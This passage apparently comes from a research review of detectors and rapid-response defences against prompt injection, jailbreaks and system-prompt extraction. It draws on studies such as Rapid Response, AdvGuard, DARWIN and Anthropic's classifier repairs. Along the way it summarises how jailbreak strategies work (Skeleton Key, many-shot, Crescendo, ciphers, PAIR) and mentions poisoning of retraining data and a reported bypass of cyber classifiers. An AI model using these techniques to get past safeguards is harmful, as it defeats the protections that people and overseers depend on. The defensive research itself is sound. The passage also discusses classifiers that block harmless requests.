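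*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites several reports that probes stop improving with more data of the same kind but keep improving with new kinds. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe trained on simulated tool responses worked nearly as well when the tools actually ran. Adding training data from real use and outside vendors improved detection on new examples from those sources.

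### A different kind of adversarial training

Fomin tried seven remedies, and the paper lists "adversarial training" among those that failed to close the gap. The term refers there to a domain-adversarial neural network, in which the adversary is a second classifier that tries to identify the source dataset. In its standard form, the method solves

$$\min_{h,\,c}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(c(h(x)),y)-\lambda\,L(g(h(x)),z)\big]$$

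Here $h$ turns a prompt's activations into features, $c$ uses them to predict the attack label $y$, and $g$ uses them to predict the dataset $z$. The features should help $c$ and hinder $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two goals. The formula has the same min-max form as the objective of Mądry and colleagues, but the maximum is over classifiers instead of changes to the input. The method doesn't alter prompts to fool the detector, so the result is not evidence about training on inputs altered in that way.

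The method raised average accuracy on held-out datasets by only 0.4 points. Accuracy rose 13 points on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, but fell 9 points on Mosscap. Giving small datasets more weight lowered the average by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8. Balancing the classes changed almost nothing, as expected, since the detector already gave both classes equal weight and nearly half the prompts were attacks. This test therefore doesn't show whether balancing the classes helps when attacks are rare in the training data.

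Fomin removed information about the source directly, by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions had no effect. Detection improved by 21 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The likely reason is that some of the directions that identify datasets also help to identify attacks.

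### Withheld attack types

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) tried to remove the obvious shortcuts from the data. The dataset has 5,441 prompts built from templates. Malicious and harmless instructions appear in the same positions, and harmless prompts also contain words such as "ignore" and "override". Akhi then fine-tuned a DeBERTa detector without adversarial training.

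On a random split the detector was 100% accurate. When Akhi withheld three attack types from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, and labelling every prompt as an attack would have scored 66.0%. The random test was easy partly because 70.1% of its prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The other test used new documents and new attack wording throughout, but these didn't make familiar attacks harder to detect. The table gives the share of attacks caught, along with results for a public detector from ProtectAI that hadn't trained on this dataset:

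| Attack type | Number of attacks | In Akhi's training data? | Akhi's detector | ProtectAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded or disguised text | 300 | No | 18.2% | 100% |
| Instruction split into parts | 180 | No | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Other languages | 8 | No | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Instruction inside a document | 190 | Yes | 100% | 78.9% |
| Instruction after a document | 133 | Yes | 100% | 80.5% |

Most of the drop in detection came from encoded text. Split instructions were almost as easy to detect as familiar attacks, perhaps because their parts remain readable English. Withheld attack types therefore vary widely in how new they are to the detector. Adding a few examples of the missing types made a consistent difference, but using a larger training set or a larger model did not.

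The name of an attack type is also a poor guide to whether a detector will recognise it. ProtectAI's detector caught 79% of the instructions hidden in Akhi's documents, but only 8% of those in Fomin's collection. When Fomin left all the datasets devoted to hidden instructions out of training, average accuracy on them fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, so training on other datasets of the same category had hardly helped.

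Testing a detector on data from the same source as its training data can give misleading results. A detector from the company deepset, trained on one part of deepset's public dataset, caught 98% of the injections in the test set and raised no false alarms. But it flagged 79% of Akhi's harmless prompts, and Fomin measured a similar rate, 82%, for a deepset detector on the larger collection. Akhi's detector caught 22% of the injections in deepset's test set.

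Larger public detectors also struggle with unfamiliar attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, some from public benchmarks and some new. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the detectors had trained on the public benchmarks, though the new prompts may also have been harder. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 study of cyber misuse, found that unfamiliar data remains difficult for both probes and detectors built on language models.

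The ranking of detectors can also change with the test data. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on data from different sources, and none was best on all of it. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a much simpler word-based detector stayed competitive on a set of difficult harmless prompts and injections.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict which jailbreaks would succeed, which is a different task from detecting attacks. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests. On familiar methods, the probes' accuracy ranged from 70% to somewhat over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The results were consistently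 better only on a Mistral model without safety training.

This suggests that jailbreaks succeed in different ways inside a model. Detectors could still catch unfamiliar ones, because these probes distinguished successful jailbreaks from failed ones, while a detector distinguishes jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Two jailbreak methods that work differently can still differ from harmless prompts in the same way.

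### A detector that looks for repeated probing

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, had much better results with unfamiliar attacks. Their detector, AdvGuard, is meant to stop people from extracting a chat model's system prompt. It looks at whole sessions as well as single queries:

1. A DeBERTa classifier reads each query and blocks obvious attempts.
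2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough.
3. It adds up the similarities $w_{ij}$ in each connected group $C$ to get $s_C=\sum_{(i,j)\in C}w_{ij}$, and picks out groups with unusually high totals.
4. A small neural network decides from the pattern of links whether such a group is an attack.

The researchers trained AdvGuard four times, leaving out a different one of four attack families each time. On average, it caught 99.98% of the groups of queries from the missing family, with no false alarms. Each test had roughly 1,000 attack groups, so AdvGuard missed about one group across all four tests.

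One attack family paraphrases its queries, one optimises the text, one uses a trained attack agent, and one makes random changes. But all of them send many similar queries, and AdvGuard measures that repetition. The neural network receives only the links and their strengths, so it has little opportunity to learn a particular family's wording. A new attack therefore differs from familiar ones mostly in ways that the detector ignores.

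The result therefore covers new ways of writing repeated queries. An attacker who extracts the prompt in one attempt leaves no pattern to find, and the network doesn't act until a group contains 30 queries. Until then, only the DeBERTa classifier offers protection, and in one set of tests it caught 69% of attack queries by itself. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also spread their queries over several accounts or vary them more, but argue that this slows extraction.

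The harmless examples also made the test easier. They came from a single pool, which the researchers split at random, so a network that rejected anything unlike that pool would have scored just as well. Real conversations can also contain many similar messages in a row. When the researchers mixed all four attack families into conversations from WildChat, AdvGuard wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless queries.

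AdvGuard's training used labelled attacks but did not include attacks generated against AdvGuard itself. With AdvGuard in place, two attack programs that adapt to the chat model's replies recovered the exact system prompt at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. But Nayan and colleagues didn't redesign either program to avoid sending similar queries.

Another detector of prompt injections, *AlignSentinel* (2026), also remained accurate after training on one group of data and testing on another, in both directions.

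### Detectors trained against an attacker

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, did use adversarial training. They started from Qwen3Guard. For each training prompt $x$, an attack program tries one disguise after another on the current detector and stops at the first that fools it. The disguised prompt $\tilde x$ keeps the original label $y$, and the detector $G$ learns from both versions:

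$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(G(\tilde x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(G(x),y)\big]$$

The program disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the detector can't treat a disguise as proof of an attack, which the SMS spam filter may have done.

The finished detector caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine safety benchmarks, more than any other detector tested, and accepted nearly all the prompts in six harmless datasets. This average doesn't separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones, so it can't show how much of the detector's robustness transfers to new attacks. Qi and colleagues argue that detectors trained on fixed datasets adapt poorly to new jailbreaks, which fits the results for detectors of AI-written text trained on a fixed set of edits.

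*DataSentinel* (2025) describes another adversarially trained detector, this one for prompt injections. Its training alternates between searching for injected instructions that evade the detector and updating the detector to catch them. Against nine published attacks, it missed at most 7% of injections and raised almost no false alarms. Like AdvGuard, it relies on a feature the attacks share, in this case that the injected text diverts the model to a different task. The results therefore don't cover injections that leave the task unchanged, such as an instruction hidden in a product review that makes the model summarise the review too favourably.

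## How quickly can a defence learn a new attack from a few examples?

No detector in these tests caught every unfamiliar attack, so developers also need a way to repair a detector after an attack gets through. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed using this repair as a defence. The developer watches for new jailbreaks, has a language model write many variants of each one, and retrains a filter on them. This is adversarial training on attacks that appear after release. The aim is to shorten how long each attack works.

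### Six jailbreaks and their altered versions

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on three chat models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each had an input guard, a separate language model that reads a prompt first and can block it. The researchers ran six published jailbreak strategies and built three sets of attacks, each with its own 100 harmful requests. The defence could learn from the first set. The second set tested it on the same version of each strategy, and the third on an altered version:

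| Strategy | Version the defence could learn from | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the request | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
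| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a simple cipher or as numbers | Uses Morse code |

The third set therefore holds out only variants of strategies that the defence was trained on. The training also covered some of the alterations, because the defence learned from all six strategies at once and ReNeLLM's ordinary version already includes the translation, misspellings and random characters that the third set applies to PAIR.

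### From one example to a thousand variants

The procedure has four steps:

1. After the chat model has answered, a judge model decides whether the answer was harmful. The prompts behind harmful answers are the observed jailbreaks.
2. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. It summarises the strategy and then writes a jailbreak that applies it to the new request.
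3. It makes 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, spread over many harmful requests.
4. The defence learns from the variants, the observed jailbreaks and a set of harmless prompts from WildChat.

Peng and colleagues compared five defences that use this material. The first fine-tunes the guard on about 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts, then resets its threshold so that it refuses about as often as before. In the second, a language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and revises any pattern that also matches a harmless prompt. The third trains a simple classifier on embeddings of whole prompts. The fourth leaves the guard's weights unchanged and shows it the five known attacks most similar to each incoming prompt. The fifth adds to the user's prompt a reminder written to counteract the most similar known attack.

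Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the familiar versions and 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the altered ones, compared with no defence.

The researchers report an average attack success rate of about 1.3% over both test sets combined. If the two sets count equally, that implies that between 2% and 3% of the altered attacks still succeeded, compared with roughly 35–40% before, and at most 0.4% of the familiar ones did.

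The text patterns achieved a more than 15-fold cut on the familiar versions but lost much more of their advantage on the altered ones. This is unsurprising, since a pattern can match an attack's exact wording without capturing what the attack does.

The defence might do worse in use than in this test. The researchers generated the test attacks beforehand, so programs such as PAIR couldn't search again for weaknesses in the retrained guard. They also acknowledge that attackers who know about the method might design jailbreaks around it.

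### More variants help more than a better writer

Fine-tuning on the single observed example of each strategy, with no variants, left an average attack success rate of 12%. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, the rate was 1.3%.

This experiment also helps show whether variety matters or only the number of training texts, which Hu and colleagues' prompts left unclear. When Peng and colleagues had fewer variants, they repeated them to keep the training set the same size. The improvement must therefore come from having different texts, although the variants differ in their harmful requests as well as their wording. Variety roughly halved the attack success rate for the text patterns and the embedding classifier, but made little difference to the added reminders.

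The capability of the model writing jailbreaks for the defence to learn from mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest. Stronger models didn't always do better, and the other defences hardly benefited from them. One possible reason is that more capable models may also be more reluctant to write jailbreaks.

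Some variants did not preserve the original attack. One was supposed to be a Skeleton Key jailbreak asking for a bomb made from household items, but the model wrote a request for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. The guard still trained on this text as an attack, so the inherited label was wrong here too. Peng and colleagues found many unfaithful variants but don't report the proportion.

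### In use at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted the method for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version. The company sorted the prompts by time, generated variants of the first half, and trained a classifier on them. On the second half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

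This is more convincing than the original benchmark in one respect, because people wrote the attacks and the defence was tested on later ones. But the earlier and later attacks came from the same exercise, and participants often refine a prompt that has nearly worked, so many later prompts may be close variants of earlier ones. The later attackers were also trying to beat the old classifier, not the retrained one.

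Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours. Deploying it sometimes took days. Anthropic's plan allows one to ten days for repairs that only adjust the classifiers, and weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the method works less well on attacks unlike those used in training.

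On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around them and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

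The model returned nineteen days after its suspension, but the retraining took less time than that because the period included reviewing the evidence with the government. The 99% applies to the specific technique in the report. That figure resembles Peng and colleagues' test on familiar versions, and Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions. The company also found that less capable models could do everything the bypass had unlocked, so the retraining repaired a fairly minor weakness.

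OpenAI uses a similar cycle for the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but tries to find the attacks itself. Its automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections in 2025, and the company responded by releasing a newly adversarially trained model. It has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says the institute attacked prototypes, then attacked again after OpenAI had strengthened them.

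### Retrieving examples instead of retraining

Retraining a model for every new attack takes computation and risks disturbing what the model already does well. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, leave the chat model unchanged and give it relevant examples when a prompt arrives:

1. Build a store of 50,000 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal.
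2. When someone reports a new jailbreak, apply it to a set of harmful requests, pair the results with refusals, and add them to the store.
3. For each incoming prompt, find the stored requests with the most similar embeddings, usually four.
4. Put these requests and their refusals in front of the user's prompt, and let the chat model answer.

The search finds new entries surprisingly well. For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for nearly all the retrieved examples to be of the right kind, even in the full store. In the main test, the researchers added 100 examples of each attack and measured the attack success rate, averaged over three chat models. The middle column uses a fixed set of refusals that doesn't change with the prompt:

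| New attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Fixed examples provided much of the protection against translation and ReNeLLM, so retrieval made the clearest difference on Skeleton Key. Even there, the results varied a lot between models. The attack's success rate fell from 52.0% to 10.2% on Llama 3.1, but only from 42.9% to 32.6% on Qwen2.5.

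Retrieval looks weaker than fine-tuning a guard. Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM come from Peng and colleagues' benchmark, where fine-tuning on one example instead of 100 removed nearly all the successful attacks of the familiar kind. The two studies used different models and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Peng and colleagues' fourth defence also retrieves similar attacks, for the guard instead of the chat model, and it did worse than fine-tuning as well.

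Retrieval is convenient because a developer can add an attack without training anything, and one store can serve several models. However, it slows down every answer. A standard knowledge test took 81.4 seconds to run with four retrieved examples and 48.9 seconds without. Chen and colleagues found little change in scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but those tests don't measure whether a model has begun refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Showing a model four refusals before every prompt might well cause it to do so.

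*From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector that keeps a memory of past attacks. Its detection improved over time, but stayed essentially flat over repeated attacks when its developers switched off memory updates. This suggests that the improvement came from the stored attacks.

### Somebody has to notice the attack

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. This is easier than recognising it beforehand, because a larger model or a person can study the answer without keeping the user waiting. Their benchmark doesn't measure how long it takes to recognise an attack or how many attacks go unnoticed. Anthropic already had the attacks for its test because it had invited people to make them.

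In ordinary use, Anthropic relies on several sources to find new attacks. Slower, more powerful classifiers review past conversations, though they could miss an attack that fools both sets of classifiers. A reward programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a forbidden field. The rewards work only if the finder would rather report a jailbreak than use or sell it. Outside firms also watch public forums and black markets. In 2026 Anthropic announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and published a draft scale for deciding which reports are most urgent. A jailbreak ranks higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, works on many tasks, and is easy to find and use.

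A program might also detect a change in incoming attacks before anyone identifies a particular jailbreak. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors a model's internal representations of these attacks and raises an alarm when their distribution shifts. It doesn't test whether any single prompt is a successful jailbreak, so a person or another program still has to find the new attack and obtain examples. Ren and colleagues' adaptive detector of AI-written text avoids that step by learning from unlabelled traffic, but it needs many similar texts to arrive together.

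The labels depend on models too. Automated judges often mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. If a judge wrongly marks an ordinary prompt as a successful jailbreak, the generator may produce hundreds of texts in the same style, all labelled as attacks. A person could prevent this with little effort by reading the few observed examples before the variants are generated.

Attackers can also deliberately poison the data used for retraining. *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 paper, showed that this can make the updated classifier block harmless prompts or let attacks through. Developers therefore can't assume that reported attacks are safe to train on just because they have labelled them as attacks.

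### Remembering earlier attacks

Training a network on new data can make it worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) measured this in communication networks by presenting six kinds of attack in sequence to a detector that kept updating itself. New attacks caused smaller drops in accuracy as the detector encountered more of them, but accuracy also fell when an earlier attack returned. It made little difference how long ago the detector had last seen that attack.

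These attacks targeted network equipment, not text, so they show only that the risk exists for detectors that keep learning. Peng and colleagues' main experiment couldn't reveal forgetting, because the guard learned all six strategies together. A direct test would train the guard on one strategy at a time and, after each update, measure its performance on every earlier strategy. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Anthropic reports such a test.

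*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) reviews the usual remedies. One is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier attacks into each new round of training. Another adds a penalty for changing parameters that earlier tasks depend on. In the best-known version, training lowers

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

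where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new attacks, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of parameter $i$ before the update, and $F_i$ estimates how much performance on earlier attacks depends on it. If $\lambda$ is too small, the detector forgets, and if it is too large, the detector can't learn the new attack.

Replay seems better suited to jailbreaks, because a developer can keep every observed attack and its variants. A thousand texts per strategy is little data by current standards. Retrieval avoids this kind of forgetting, because adding an entry to the store does not change any parameters.

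### Repairs that block too much

The easiest way to stop a new attack is to block everything that resembles it, which can include harmless prompts. When Peng and colleagues tested five defences on harmless prompts from WildChat, refusals increased for all five, and least for the fine-tuned guard. But the guard had also trained on harmless WildChat prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have partly adjusted to the dataset.

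Anthropic's own test shows the effect on specialists. After the retraining that cut attack success to 0.53%, the classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. The company expected training on more harmless biology to lower that rate. In the Fable 5 case, the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many.

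Making a classifier more precise can take longer than making it stricter. Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked nearly all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining, after which the system passed on about 85% fewer biology-related requests. The original filter was broad by design rather than because of a hasty repair, but separating harmless requests from dangerous ones takes much the same work in either case.

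### Can repairs keep up with attackers?

Suppose attackers start looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the developer has fixed the last one. If they need $S$ days to find it, and the developer needs $D$ days to notice and fix it, the share of time during which a jailbreak works is

$$\frac{D}{D+S}$$

In 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. For that to hold, attackers must take four to nine times as long to find a new jailbreak as the defender took to repair the last one. After a three-day repair, the next jailbreak would have to take 12 to 27 days to appear, and after a ten-day repair, 40 to 90 days.

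The best evidence on $S$ comes from a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on a first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, or roughly six working days. If a new jailbreak took six days to find, even a three-day repair would be too slow to meet Anthropic's expectation. But most people who tried never succeeded, and the company argues that each repair should make the next jailbreak harder to find, because training against some kinds of jailbreak has also protected its classifiers against others. On the other hand, several groups can search at once, and the classifiers in use in 2025 were smaller than those in the challenge.

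Attackers can move much faster when they only need to alter a known jailbreak. A program such as PAIR can try many versions in the hour or two it takes to evaluate a new classifier. The result on altered versions therefore matters more than the 99.6%. If one repair also stops most of the obvious alterations, attackers have to find a new strategy, which is slow.

How much harm a delay of a few days in fixing an attack causes depends on what the attacker wants. Anthropic assumes that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stops working after three days may be of little use. A single successful prompt injection can be enough to steal a password, and the fix protects only people who would have been attacked later. OpenAI relies on rapid fixes for its browser, and it told users in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to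 be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).
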